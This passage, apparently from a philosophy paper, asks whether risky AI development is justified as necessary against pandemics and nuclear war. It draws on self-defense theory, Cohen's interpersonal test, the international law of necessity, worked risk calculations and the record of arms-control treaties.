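The paper distinguishes two versions of the necessity condition. Agent-centred necessity requires each person to choose the least harmful of her own options. Target-centred necessity limits the harm to the target to the least that any available defender would need to inflict. Suppose that X can stop an attack by inflicting either ten or five units of harm, and that Y can stop it by inflicting either four or three. Agent-centred necessity allows X to inflict five units and Y to inflict three, but does not determine which of them should act. Target-centred necessity allows only the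 three units, so X must leave the defence to Y.

The paper tests these versions on a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A driver keeps his car in good order and drives carefully, but a freak accident sends the car towards a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save himself only by destroying the car with a grenade, which will kill the driver. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may do so, because the driver chose to drive and is therefore slightly more responsible for the danger.

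A second version of the case adds a rescuer who can and will press a button that raises spikes on the road, which would stop the car and only injure the driver. On the agent-centred version of the necessity test, throwing the grenade still passes, since the pedestrian has no gentler way of saving himself. On the target-centred version, it is unnecessary and so impermissible. The paper favors this second verdict on the ground that defensive harm is meant to prevent a wrong, not to punish anyone, and killing the driver prevents no further wrong when someone else will stop him by injuring him. The means of defense a person has are also largely a matter of luck, so there is little reason to consider only those.

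Target-centred necessity broadens the option set to include what other defenders will do, but not everything they could do. In the paper's example, the rescuer is able and willing to act, and the victim knows it. If the rescuer instead stood by the button and refused to press it, the pedestrian would have only the grenade. A government that could fund biodefense but will not is like the rescuer who refuses. Critics of the AI route therefore cannot show that an AI company's more dangerous method is unnecessary just by pointing out that governments could reduce the danger from pandemics with much less risk.

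Under uncertainty, the verdict can also depend on whether we judge an act by all the facts (fact-relative) or by what the agent has reason to believe (evidence-relative). Suppose the rescuer is going to press the button, but the pedestrian cannot know this. Throwing the grenade is then impermissible in the fact-relative sense but permissible in the evidence-relative sense. Similarly, a company might reasonably believe that no government will fund biodefense, and build risky AI just before one does. Its decision could be justified on its evidence even though the risk was unnecessary.

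The agent may also have a duty to reduce the uncertainty. If the victim can persuade the rescuer to act without unreasonable sacrifice to himself, he may have to try before using greater force. In the paper's example, country A could stop a rogue state only by a military intervention that would kill many innocent people, but country B could stop it by diplomatic pressure. If A can persuade B to apply that pressure, the intervention may be unnecessary, even though it is the only effective measure A could take by itself.

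The driver cases concern defensive harm to the person who poses the threat, whereas the risk from AI falls on bystanders, so the verdicts in those cases do not apply directly to AI. Elsewhere, the paper discusses a case that involves a bystander. A villain is about to drop a victim through a trap door into a crocodile swamp. The victim can save himself by pushing the villain away, but the villain would then knock over a bystander, and a crocodile would bite off two of her toes. Losing two toes is a proportionate harm when a life is at stake. But if a rescuer will stop the villain without hurting anyone, the victim must leave it to her. The same may hold if the rescuer's method would make a different bystander lose one toe. Risk to bystanders is therefore an additional reason to let a safer defender act.

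It is unclear how much risk a victim must accept while waiting for a rescuer. The paper suggests that someone about to be killed by a trolley may divert it, even if this breaks a bystander's leg, when the rescuer seems slow. If the trolley would only break the victim's legs, he may have to wait rather than divert it and break a bystander's foot, since he would recover. Neither case closely resembles the choice about AI, where acting and waiting could both lead to deaths.

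### Four agents and their options

An AI company can build risky AI, delay it, or decline to build it. It can also lobby for biodefense, pay for research, or offer to hold back if its rivals do. It cannot pass a national budget or sign a treaty, so its options include working towards the political route but not completing it. The company could rightly say that refraining from AI would not by itself produce vaccines. But it would still have to compare building AI with the option of refraining while using its money and influence to get governments to act.

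Goodin's principle lets us test the company's excuse by asking whether it would stop if governments funded biodefense and agreed to cut their warheads. If it would build the same AI anyway, for revenue or scientific prestige, the governments' refusal does not explain its conduct. The company would still have no power over the budget, but it could no longer claim that it was willing to cooperate and others had let it down.

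Biodefense is clearly an option for a single government, because the refusal its leaders would cite is their own. Actualism would help them only if the program depended on later choices they could not secure. Suppose they start a ten-year program and a later government cancels it halfway, at greater cost than buying masks at the outset. The cancellation is somebody else's choice for the present leaders, but the state lasts through both governments, so for the state it is another case of Procrastinate's neglect. A long-term contract or an independent fund might protect the program from cancellation, and then even a securitist would count the whole program as an option.

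The same government cannot carry out mutual warhead cuts alone. It can offer them, invite inspectors, or make a small cut first, and it should judge these steps by how its rival would respond. The rival's refusal may remove the treaty from the government's options, but it doesn't affect whether the government can pursue its own biodefense program.

Two rival governments, judged together, are physically able to disarm, but they may have no procedure for choosing to do so together. This puts them in much the same position as Slice and Patch. On Estlund's account, there can be a plural requirement that both disarm, although neither has a duty to disarm alone. On Goodin's account, each government can cite the other's refusal as an excuse only if it would disarm with a willing partner.

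Unlike Slice and Patch, who would go golfing regardless, the rivals may each want the cuts but suspect that the other would cheat. Two such governments could both pass Goodin's test and still keep all their warheads for lack of assurance, which each could try to provide by opening its own sites to inspection. Neither could call the treaty unavailable merely because the other had so far been suspicious. If one government had offered inspections and its rival would reject any such offer, the treaty would no longer be among the first government's options, even if the two could achieve it together.

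Humanity has the widest set of options because it includes everything people could do together, such as disarming, building biodefenses and leaving risky AI unbuilt. No one outside humanity could remove these options by refusing to cooperate. If humanity were an agent, it could not excuse itself by citing its own refusal, just as Bill could not excuse himself by citing his selfishness. But humanity has no procedure for choosing among these options, and Estlund warns that even a single society may not be an agent. It may therefore be true that humanity ought to disarm, as a judgment about how people should act together, without this implying what any one person should do.

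In the necessity argument, the word "we" can refer to two different groups. When a company's executives say that we must build AI because we will not cooperate, the first "we" is the company and the second is mostly governments. The claim is defensible if it means that the company should plan around what governments will do. It does not show that humanity has no safer option, and a government that repeats it is partly citing its own refusal to cooperate.

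## Whether those who block an alternative can cite its absence

A government that has refused for years to fund biodefense may say that risky AI is the only protection left against engineered pandemics. A doctor in another country may say the same. Both could be factually right, but only the government helped create the situation. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, examined how this kind of difference affects an argument.

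### The kidnapper's argument

Cohen's example is an argument for paying a ransom:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will not return this child unless its parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay.

A police officer could offer this argument in good faith. Cohen accepts that paying is often justified, even though it gives in to a threat and may encourage more kidnapping. But suppose the kidnapper tells the parents that children belong with their parents, that he will return theirs only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The premises are still true, but he should be ashamed to say this because he makes the second one true. His main wrong is the kidnapping rather than the speech, and the parents may need to hear his terms to get their child back. But unlike the police officer, he has to explain why he does not simply return the child, and he has no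 decent answer.

Cohen was ultimately arguing against a defense of economic inequality. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Defenders said that talented people would work harder at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit. Cohen did not dispute this. He imagined a poor person asking a rich person why the rich would work less at 60 percent, when they would still be much better off than the poor. Cohen argued that the rich cannot reply that their extra income is necessary to help the poor, because "it is they who make it necessary."

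The poor may still have reason to accept the lower tax, because they can take the intentions of the rich as given, but the rich cannot treat their own intentions that way. Likewise, an AI company or a government can plan around other people's refusals but has to justify its own.

### The interpersonal test

Cohen turned this into a general test for arguments about policy, the interpersonal test. An argument passes if it would still justify the policy when any member of society put it to any other. It fails if some speaker would face a demand for justification that he could not meet. A policy can still be right when an argument for it fails. Laws against theft are justified only because some people steal without justification, and Cohen has no objection to such laws. But part of what a failed argument relies on remains unjustified.

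A speaker can help to make a premise true and still pass Cohen's test. An overworked surgeon whose life would be miserable without high pay has a good answer to the poor person's question. Cohen also allows people to favor their own interests to a reasonable extent, though he doubts that this justifies the inequality he saw in Britain. And if the rich were unable to work as hard at the higher tax rate, they would not be making the premise true by choice. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler questioned Cohen on this last point, noting that some runners reach their best times only in competition. Cohen conceded that he had not ruled out similar limits on what people can do without high pay. A government might likewise claim that elected leaders cannot keep spending on dangers that voters do not notice. That would be a defense, but the government would need evidence that leaders are unable to do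 so, because a record of not spending is equally consistent with unwillingness.

Speakers can avoid these questions by leaving themselves out of the argument. Cohen noticed that British academics who wanted higher salaries and were inclined to emigrate said "Academics will go abroad" rather than "We'll go abroad." An AI executive who says that companies will race no matter what anyone does is also describing some of his own decisions as if they were other people's.

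In some disputes each side can make the kidnapper's argument against the other. When Cohen was writing, Lithuania was seeking independence from the Soviet Union. Soviet generals could say that bloodshed should be avoided, that they would use force if the Lithuanians persisted, and that the Lithuanians should therefore give up. The Lithuanians could answer that they would persist even if the generals used force, so the generals should give up their plan. Each side would treat its own intention as fixed and the other's as open to change. Nuclear rivals do the same when each calls a treaty impossible because of terms that it refuses to accept. The rivals may not be equally at fault. If one state cheats on a treaty and the other leaves because of the cheating, only the state that left can justify what it did.

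### Necessity in international law

The kidnapper asks other people to act, whereas a state that pleads necessity is defending its own act. International law restricts that plea when the state helped to create the emergency. The rule is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up. Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity for breaking an international obligation only if doing so:

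- is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and
- does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

Even then, the plea fails if the obligation excludes it or if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity." The articles are more lenient about distress, in which a state's agent breaks a rule to save lives, for instance by sheltering a ship from a storm in foreign waters. A state loses that plea only if the danger was due to its own conduct, and many states that plead distress have contributed to the danger in some way.

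The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of the necessity rule in the 1997 Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary suspended its share of the work and later abandoned the dam at Nagymaros, pleading "ecological necessity." It feared for the river's wildlife and Budapest's drinking water.

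The court accepted that the environment was an essential interest of Hungary's but rejected the plea because the dangers were too uncertain. A distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it has already been shown to be certain. Hungary also had other ways to respond. It could have kept adding gravel to the riverbed below the dam, or purified river water for Budapest. The court counted these measures as alternatives even though they would have cost more. Negotiations that might have changed the project were also still under way.

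The court added that even if Hungary had proved that a necessity existed, it could not have relied on it, because Hungary had "helped, by act or omission to bring it about." Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies. It asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, then suspended it three months after the second request. The court recognized that Hungary was going through profound political change in 1989, but still held the state to its earlier decisions.

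Article 25 covers states that break international obligations, so it would not govern a company's decision to build AI. If it were used as a model, the AI route would have great difficulty meeting its conditions. An engineered pandemic is a serious possibility but not certain. Biodefense would count as another means even if it were expensive. A technology that might kill everyone also endangers an essential interest of the international community as a whole. A defender of the AI route could reply that this standard is too strict for existential risk, since people who wait until extinction is certain will be too late to prevent it. That is a good reason to relax the requirement of imminence, but not to overlook other means of protection.

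### The driver and the firebreak

Criminal law raises the same problem for individuals. In an example from Paul Robinson's *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), a driver's defective muffler starts a forest fire, and the driver burns a strip of land as a firebreak to limit the damage. Someone uninvolved in the original fire could defend against an arson charge by showing that burning the strip prevented a greater harm. Robinson found that several American jurisdictions denied this defense to anyone who had contributed to the emergency, even without fault. He objected that a driver who starts a fire blamelessly is no more to blame than someone who did not start it.

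Other jurisdictions denied the defense only to people who were at fault, which Robinson also found too crude. This rule leaves unclear whether the driver has to be careless about the muffler, the chance of a spark, or the chance that he would later need a firebreak. Under it, a driver who started the forest fire carelessly would also be convicted of the same intentional arson as one who started it on purpose.

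Russell Christopher (2017) writes in *Exculpation as Inculpation* that the law mostly bars a defense when the defendant contrived the conditions for it, but that most criminal law theorists would allow the defense and punish the contriving instead. Larry Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, finds nothing paradoxical in this, because a person can be blameless for what he does later but culpable for having caused the need to do it.

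The theorists' approach is better for people in the path of the fire. If burning the firebreak made the driver an arsonist, he would have a reason to drive away and let the fire reach them. But if he escaped all liability, anyone who wanted to burn a neighbor's field could start a forest fire first. Punishing him only for the first fire avoids both problems.

### Governments that declined to act

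Suppose a minister says that risky AI is necessary because the country has no biodefense program. Citizens can ask why the government did not fund one, and some ministers will have a good answer. A poor country may have spent the money on fighting malaria, which was already killing people. A rich country that skipped an affordable program because few voters asked for it has a much weaker answer. It differs from a kidnapper in that it demands nothing in return for biodefense and its own people are among those at risk. Its fault is neglect, which it still has to account for.

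New leaders can truthfully blame the neglect on their predecessors. This may clear them personally, but it does not clear the state, as Hungary found, or excuse them if they continue the neglect.

Many others can cite the failures of governments without embarrassment, including citizens who campaigned for biodefense and states that would have signed any fair treaty on warheads. The necessity argument therefore does not fail just because some of the people who use it helped make its premises true.

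### What AI companies help to make true

A company that lobbies against AI regulation may help remove the alternative of building the same AI later or under stricter safeguards, though its lobbying does not make biodefense unavailable. If a company pays for lobbying or election campaigns that defeat binding rules, and then says it cannot slow down because no rules bind its rivals, it is citing a lack of rules that it helped cause.

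Such a company could still have a good answer if the rules would have burdened small developers without making anyone safer, or would have moved the work to countries with weaker safeguards. But these are objections to particular rules. A company that raises them should be able to name a binding rule it would support, and should be working to get it passed.

Companies that support regulation have a better case for citing its absence. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. If a legislature rejected such rules despite a company's real efforts, that company could fairly say it had not chosen to compete without them. A public call for rules is only modest evidence of real effort, because it requires little of the company and because a weak national law can replace stronger local ones. Supporting a specific bill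 whose duties would slow the company's own work would be better evidence, as would refusing to fund trade associations and political groups that oppose such bills. Private donations by a company's investors are harder to judge, since the company may not control them, but it can say publicly whether it agrees with the campaigns they fund.

A company might answer that its lobbying makes no difference because its rivals would defeat the rules without it. Cohen considers a similar excuse from one member of a large band of kidnappers, who says truthfully that the child would remain captive whatever he did. Cohen thinks this member may be less responsible than a kidnapper working alone, but that his part is still unjustified.

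Saying that critics would do the same in the company's place also does little to justify its conduct. Cohen compares this to a slaveholder telling a slave that the slave, too, would have kept slaves if he had been born a master. Even if the prediction is true, it does not show that keeping slaves is justifiable.

### When the alternative is really gone

None of this changes the danger to other people. If only advanced AI could prevent a pandemic, the people it would save would have the same claim to protection whether or not the AI's developer had lobbied against regulation. A company's hypocrisy therefore does not show that the AI route is unnecessary. Building AI could be the least bad option left, and the company could still be to blame for helping to remove a better one.

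However, this defense works only for alternatives that the agent can no longer restore. The driver cannot undo the forest fire, but the kidnapper can still return the child. A government without a biodefense program is usually closer to the kidnapper, because it can fund the program in its next budget. It is like the driver only if the danger will arrive before the program could work. A company can stop opposing regulation tomorrow, though it cannot recover the years in which a defeated bill would have been in force.

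The speaker's past conduct also affects how far others should trust the claim that no alternative is available. A company that expects to profit from AI may be right that there is none, but it has a reason to overlook alternatives. The International Court of Justice stressed that a state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. An AI company that pleads necessity could similarly submit its case to an independent body before it imposes the risk.

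### What the responsible party still owes

An agent that was right to act may still owe something to the people it endangered. Hungary accepted that even a successful plea of necessity would not release it from compensating Czechoslovakia. The International Law Commission notes that a state can owe compensation for a lawful act, such as taking property for a public purpose, and may have to restore the earlier situation after a lawful activity ends. George Fletcher, a legal scholar Robinson cites, would allow the driver's defense but make him pay for the harm he caused.

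Restoring the alternative matters most when the party citing its absence helped remove it. A government that accepts risky AI because it neglected biodefense should start funding biodefense at once, so that people depend on the AI as briefly as possible. A company that helped defeat safety rules should work to get comparable ones adopted.

Any permission to impose the risk should also end when the need for it ends. In an arbitration between France and New Zealand, the tribunal accepted that France could remove an officer from the Pacific island of Hao for medical treatment, although an agreement required him to stay there, but it found France in breach for not sending him back once the medical reasons had passed. A developer that cites the lack of biodefense to justify the extra risk would likewise have to stop imposing it once biodefense was in place. An AI system may be impossible to recall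 once copies have spread, so a developer that makes this argument should keep its system where it can still shut it down.

Compensation can help only with harms short of extinction. Developers could insure against smaller accidents and share the gains from AI with people who had no say in the decision. For the largest risks, they would have to help the people they endanger before any accident happens, and spending more on making the AI safe would probably help those people more than a payment would.

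Responsibility may be divided between parties. If a government neglected biodefense and a company that had argued for it then built AI in response, the government should pay for the missing program, and the company would be answerable for the risk its AI adds. If the company had also campaigned against safety rules, it would also share responsibility for the lack of a safer way to build the AI.

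## How the chance of success changes the necessity verdict

In step 3 of the necessity argument, a political measure counts either as a real alternative or as none. Most proposals have a chance of success somewhere between zero and certainty. A government might have a one-in-four chance of getting a biodefense program through its legislature, and two rival states might have a one-in-ten chance of agreeing to halve their warheads.

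Such odds can be taken into account in two ways. A filter removes any option whose chance of success is below some threshold and compares the rest as if they would succeed. A discount keeps every option and weights the good it would do by its chance of success. Two people who agree on every probability can still reach opposite verdicts on risky AI if one filters and the other discounts.

### The trouble with thresholds

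A filter is useful because nobody has time to weigh every conceivable policy. Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no test removes only policies with zero chance of success, but the necessity argument needs a much higher threshold to remove biodefense.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2004), in *How Do We Define the Feasible Set?*, doubts that anyone could say where such a threshold lies. It seems feasible for people to give 1 percent more of their income to charity, and utopian to expect them to give 90 percent. But no particular dollar makes giving infeasible, because each additional dollar only makes it somewhat less feasible. Cowen concludes that anyone looking for the "best feasible option" has to trade off how good an option is against how feasible it is.

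He does not say how to make that trade-off, which is hard when the options have different goals. It is easier here because both routes aim to lower existential risk. A 30 percent chance of removing six percentage points of risk lowers risk by 1.8 points in expectation, and people can compare that directly with AI's expected effect on that risk.

### Probability in self-defense

Philosophers of self-defense have run into the same problem. On the traditional view, a defensive act is unnecessary only if a less harmful alternative is at least as likely to succeed. By this test, if AI were the surest protection against pandemics and war, it would count as necessary even if a safer route were only slightly less likely to work.

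In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan gives a counterexample to the traditional test. Ten killers are about to murder 100 innocent people. A third party could kill all ten, with a 99 percent chance of saving the 100. Or he could kill only one of them, using a method that is certain to save the 100 but also kills two bystanders. The traditional test selects the certain method. McMahan thinks the third party should accept the slightly lower chance and spare the bystanders. He instead proposes a "trade-off interpretation", on which the necessary option is the one with the morally best balance of harm prevented and harm caused.

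Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, reaches a similar view by testing several thresholds. Suppose a defender has a 90 percent chance of saving his life by shooting his attacker dead, and a 50 percent chance by disarming her, which would break her rib. If any chance of success is enough, he must disarm her even if the chance were 10 percent, which gives his own life too little weight. If he may insist on the best available chance, he may kill her even when disarming her would work 85 percent of the time. This gives her life too little weight, since killing her would raise his chance of survival by only five percentage points. Lazar argues that any other threshold invites similar counterexamples.

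His solution is to compare options in pairs. A more harmful option is necessary only if the extra risk it averts justifies the extra risk it inflicts. Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second is unnecessary because its five extra units of harm avert only four more. These units are morally weighted, so harm to a bystander counts for more than the same harm to an attacker.

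Lazar compares only the options available to the defender. An AI company cannot enact biodefense itself, so the comparison includes trying to get it enacted, weighted by the chance of success.

McMahan considers a victim who can stop a murderer either by killing him or by a gentler method that leaves her with a painful bruise. Both methods would save her life, so the only reason to kill him is to avoid the bruise, which does not justify killing him. Similarly, if biodefense would remove most of the danger from pandemics, AI's defenders can cite only the remaining danger as a reason to build it.

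### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works.

- If nobody acts, pandemics, war and other dangers carry a 10 percent existential risk over the next century.
- The AI route adds a 6 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. If humanity survives that, AI lowers the risk from the other dangers to 2 percent.
- The political route lowers the risk from the other dangers to 4 percent if governments enact it, and leaves it at 10 percent if they do not.

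On the AI route, humanity has to survive both the AI and the remaining dangers, so the total risk is 1 − 0.94 × 0.98, or about 7.9 percent. That is lower than the risk of doing nothing but higher than the risk under a successful political program.

Suppose somebody excludes options with less than a 50 percent chance of success. If the political program has a 49 percent chance, it is excluded and AI looks necessary. If it has a 51 percent chance, it is included and AI looks unnecessary, because the program's 4 percent risk is lower than AI's 7.9 percent. The verdict reverses although almost nothing about the world has changed. A low threshold causes the opposite mistake. With a threshold of 10 percent, a program with an 11 percent chance would count as an alternative with a 4 percent risk, though relying on it would leave a risk of about 9.3 percent.

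Discounting the program's benefit by its chance of being enacted avoids both mistakes. If *q* is the chance that governments enact the program, trying politics alone leaves a risk of 4*q* + 10(1 − *q*) percent. This equals the 7.9 percent risk of building AI when *q* is about 35 percent, and above that chance, trying politics is safer. At 40 percent, for instance, the program would probably not pass, but the total risk would be 7.6 percent.

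### Politics first, with AI in reserve

In the example so far, people live with the 10 percent risk for the rest of the century if politics fails. They could instead try politics for ten years and build AI only if that fails. Ten years is a tenth of the century, so waiting adds about one percentage point of risk. If politics fails, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.94 × 0.98, or about 8.8 percent. Trying politics first is now better than building AI at once if politics has more than about a 19 percent chance of success.

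The break-even chance of political success falls when AI is held in reserve, because political failure then adds less risk. Compared with building AI immediately, political success lowers risk by about 3.9 points in either case. Political failure raises it by 2.1 points without AI in reserve and by only 0.9 with it. Trying politics first also leaves people able to build AI later, whereas they couldn't go back and try politics after an AI catastrophe.

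The example also assumes that AI is just as dangerous after ten years of waiting. If safety research lowered the risk from 6 percent to about 5 percent in that time, waiting would do no harm overall, and politics would be worth trying however small its chance of success.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) offers rough estimates of this effect. He puts the risk from superintelligence built in 2022 at 50 percent, and guesses that each year of research on making it safe would lower that by about one percentage point. Each year of waiting would also add about 0.003 points of risk from natural disasters and familiar human dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts the larger risk from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8 percent over the century, which is less than a tenth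 of a point a year if spread evenly. Even if safety research made only a tenth of the progress he guesses, it would roughly offset the added risk from waiting. The calculation would favor waiting less if the danger from synthetic biology were concentrated in the next few years.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 rather than ban it. The group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. Like the example, its plan postpones AI without giving it up, but the delay does not depend on whether treaties or biodefense succeed.

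### Rivals and closing windows

The break-even chance of 19 percent assumes that everyone waits. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a careless rival builds AI during the ten years, with a 12 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 6. If the rival does build it, the total risk is about 13.8 percent. The 10 percent chance of this happening raises the break-even chance for politics from 19 to about 33 percent. If the chance of such a rival is above about 40 percent, building AI at once is safer even if governments would otherwise be certain to enact the political program.

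Models of AI races reach different conclusions about whether rivals would wait. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hit all the competitors equally, so the risk cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy its AI, and even a larger catastrophe does not deter them. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by contrast, pausing is in a country's own interest once the risk of catastrophe passes a certain threshold. But the threshold can differ between countries, so the leader may want to pause while the country behind it still prefers to race.

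A rival's behavior therefore depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. So a developer that says it cannot wait because of its rivals should ask whether better evidence of the danger, or an offer to pause together, would change their plans. It should also have some reason to think its own AI would be safer than theirs, since the example assumes the rival's AI is twice as risky.

The opportunity to build AI relatively safely might also disappear. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which powerful chips become so cheap that many small groups could build superintelligence. Some could not afford safety teams, and governments would find it harder to monitor them all. In the example, if delay raised AI's risk from 6 percent to more than about 7.2 percent, building it after ten years would be no better than continuing without it. The reserve option would then be worthless, and the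 break-even chance for politics would return to 35 percent. McAleese suggests also slowing hardware progress, which would reduce this problem but require even more cooperation.

### Partial and combined measures

Political efforts can also succeed in part. Suppose biodefense without a warhead treaty would lower the risk from 10 percent to 7. Suppose also that governments have a 15 percent chance of achieving both measures, a 45 percent chance of achieving only biodefense, and a 40 percent chance of achieving neither. The expected risk is then 0.15 × 4 + 0.45 × 7 + 0.4 × 10, or about 7.8 percent. That is slightly better than building AI, even though the full program's chance of success is well below 35 percent. Proving that the full program is unlikely to succeed therefore doesn't show that politics is the worse option.

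People can also combine the two routes. Biodefense alone leaves a risk of 7 percent. If biodefense also halved the 2 percent that AI leaves, the total risk with both would be about 6.9 percent. Someone who has decided to build AI should therefore still want biodefense, which lowers the total risk by about a point. But once a country has biodefense, adding AI lowers the total by only about 0.1 points, because AI averts slightly more than six points of other risk and inflicts six points of its own. On Lazar's account, AI would then be unnecessary if the risk it inflicts deserves even a little extra moral weight.

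Political measures may be worth less if AI is coming soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that people should leave most problems to a safe superintelligence. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, for example, searching for drugs by hand today helps mainly until that AI arrives. The same could apply to vaccines. However, protection during that period makes waiting less dangerous. If biodefense cut the risk from other dangers by 30 percent, ten years of waiting would add 0.7 points of risk rather than one.

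Bostrom finds a similar effect for ordinary mortality. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer superintelligence at about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. He notes that this medicine might come from specialized AI, which would be another way to combine protection with delay.

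Developers could also build a system without fully deploying it. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after highly capable AI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good. His model measures years of life, so its pause lengths don't apply to the example, but waiting for test results before deciding is still valuable there.

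McAleese favors differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Slowing synthetic biology along with AI would give researchers more time to make AI safe without exposing people to new pathogens in the meantime, but governments would have to restrict several industries at once. This broader slowdown might be less likely to succeed than biodefense, which is a reason to give it less weight but still consider it. The comparison is therefore among different mixtures of partial measures, delay and limited use of AI.

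### Which estimate matters most

The table shows how likely enactment must be for trying politics to be better than building AI at once, when each estimate in the original example is changed by two percentage points. Before any change, the threshold is 35 percent for politics alone and 19 percent with AI in reserve. The risk added by waiting stays at a tenth of the risk from doing nothing.

| Estimate changed | Politics alone: two points lower | Politics alone: two points higher | AI in reserve: two points lower | AI in reserve: two points higher |
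|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe (6%) | 68% | 3% | 33% | 3% |
| Other risk left after AI (2%) | 67% | 4% | 32% | 4% |
| Other risk if nobody acts (10%) | 3% | 52% | 3% | 22% |
| Other risk after political success (4%) | 27% | 53% | 14% | 33% |

Where the last two columns show 3 or 4 percent, building AI after ten years would be worse than going without it, so having it in reserve does not help.

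A percentage point of risk from AI matters about as much as a percentage point of the risk that AI leaves behind, but people disagree far more about the risk from AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites median forecasts of extinction from superintelligence of around 5 percent, and surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of a comparably bad outcome. In the example, if the risk from AI is 5 percent, politics alone would need a 52 percent chance of success to match the AI route. If it is 10 percent, the AI route would leave a total risk of 11.8 percent, which is worse than doing nothing.

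Political feasibility affects the verdict only if the risk from AI is between about 2 and 8 percent. Below that range, AI is better than even a successful political program. Above it, AI is worse than doing nothing, however unlikely the treaties are. A defender who argues only that governments will never cooperate has therefore left out the most important estimate, the risk from AI.

The table also changes one estimate at a time, but the estimates may be connected. For example, governments that cannot cooperate on biodefense may also fail to make AI safe.

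### Consent and who bears the risk

The calculation gives the same 7.9 percent whether or not anyone has agreed to the risk. It also counts a death caused by AI no more heavily than a death AI could have prevented, although a lesser-evil justification requires the good to far exceed the harm.

Giving even slightly more weight to risk from AI would change the result. If each point of that risk counts as 1.2 points, the AI route scores about 9.1 instead of 7.9, and the break-even chance for politics alone falls from 35 to about 15 percent. If each point counts as slightly more than 1.35, AI is worse than doing nothing. The extra weight could be small because AI would also protect the people it endangers, but this argument is more convincing if they have a say in the decision, since some of them may not want to accept the risk in return for the protection.

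The total also leaves out differences between people. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from early superintelligence, while young and comfortable people have less to lose by waiting. A delay that is best for the population as a whole could therefore deprive some people of their only chance of a cure, and an early launch could endanger others who had little need for it.

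Whether people are choosing for themselves also matters. On Lazar's account, more than one option can satisfy necessity, and a defender may choose a less effective one because he is reluctant to cause harm. McMahan likewise thinks a victim may let an attacker break her legs rather than kill him, but suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her may not make that sacrifice on her behalf. If so, citizens could reasonably vote to accept more danger from pandemics rather than build risky AI, but a government that made the same choice without asking them would have more to justify. It would also have to justify building the AI without asking them, even if the AI lowered the total risk.

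## What the record of arms control shows about achievability

The worked example used invented chances of political success. Defenders of the AI route usually base their estimates on history. They say that arms control, in which states agree to limit or give up weapons, has failed too often to be relied on. Testing this claim means asking whether states can reach and keep such agreements. How far the agreements lowered the risk of war is a separate question.

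### Agreements that failed or ended

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member countries but no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons program. From 1995, negotiators worked on a verification protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a hidden program but might expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefense laboratories. The negotiations collapsed and never resumed.

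A newer working group has verification on its agenda again, along with six other subjects. After its August 2026 session it had only five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to follow scientific developments but still disagreed about controls on transfers of biological materials.

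Two nuclear treaties ended when the United States withdrew. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defenses so that neither superpower would need more missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses. The United States left in 2002 because it wanted defenses against smaller states such as North Korea. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also objected that the treaty did not limit how many such missiles China could build.

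New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. As the Los Angeles Times reports in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his administration never formally replied, according to The American Conservative's *Salvaging a New START* (2026). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

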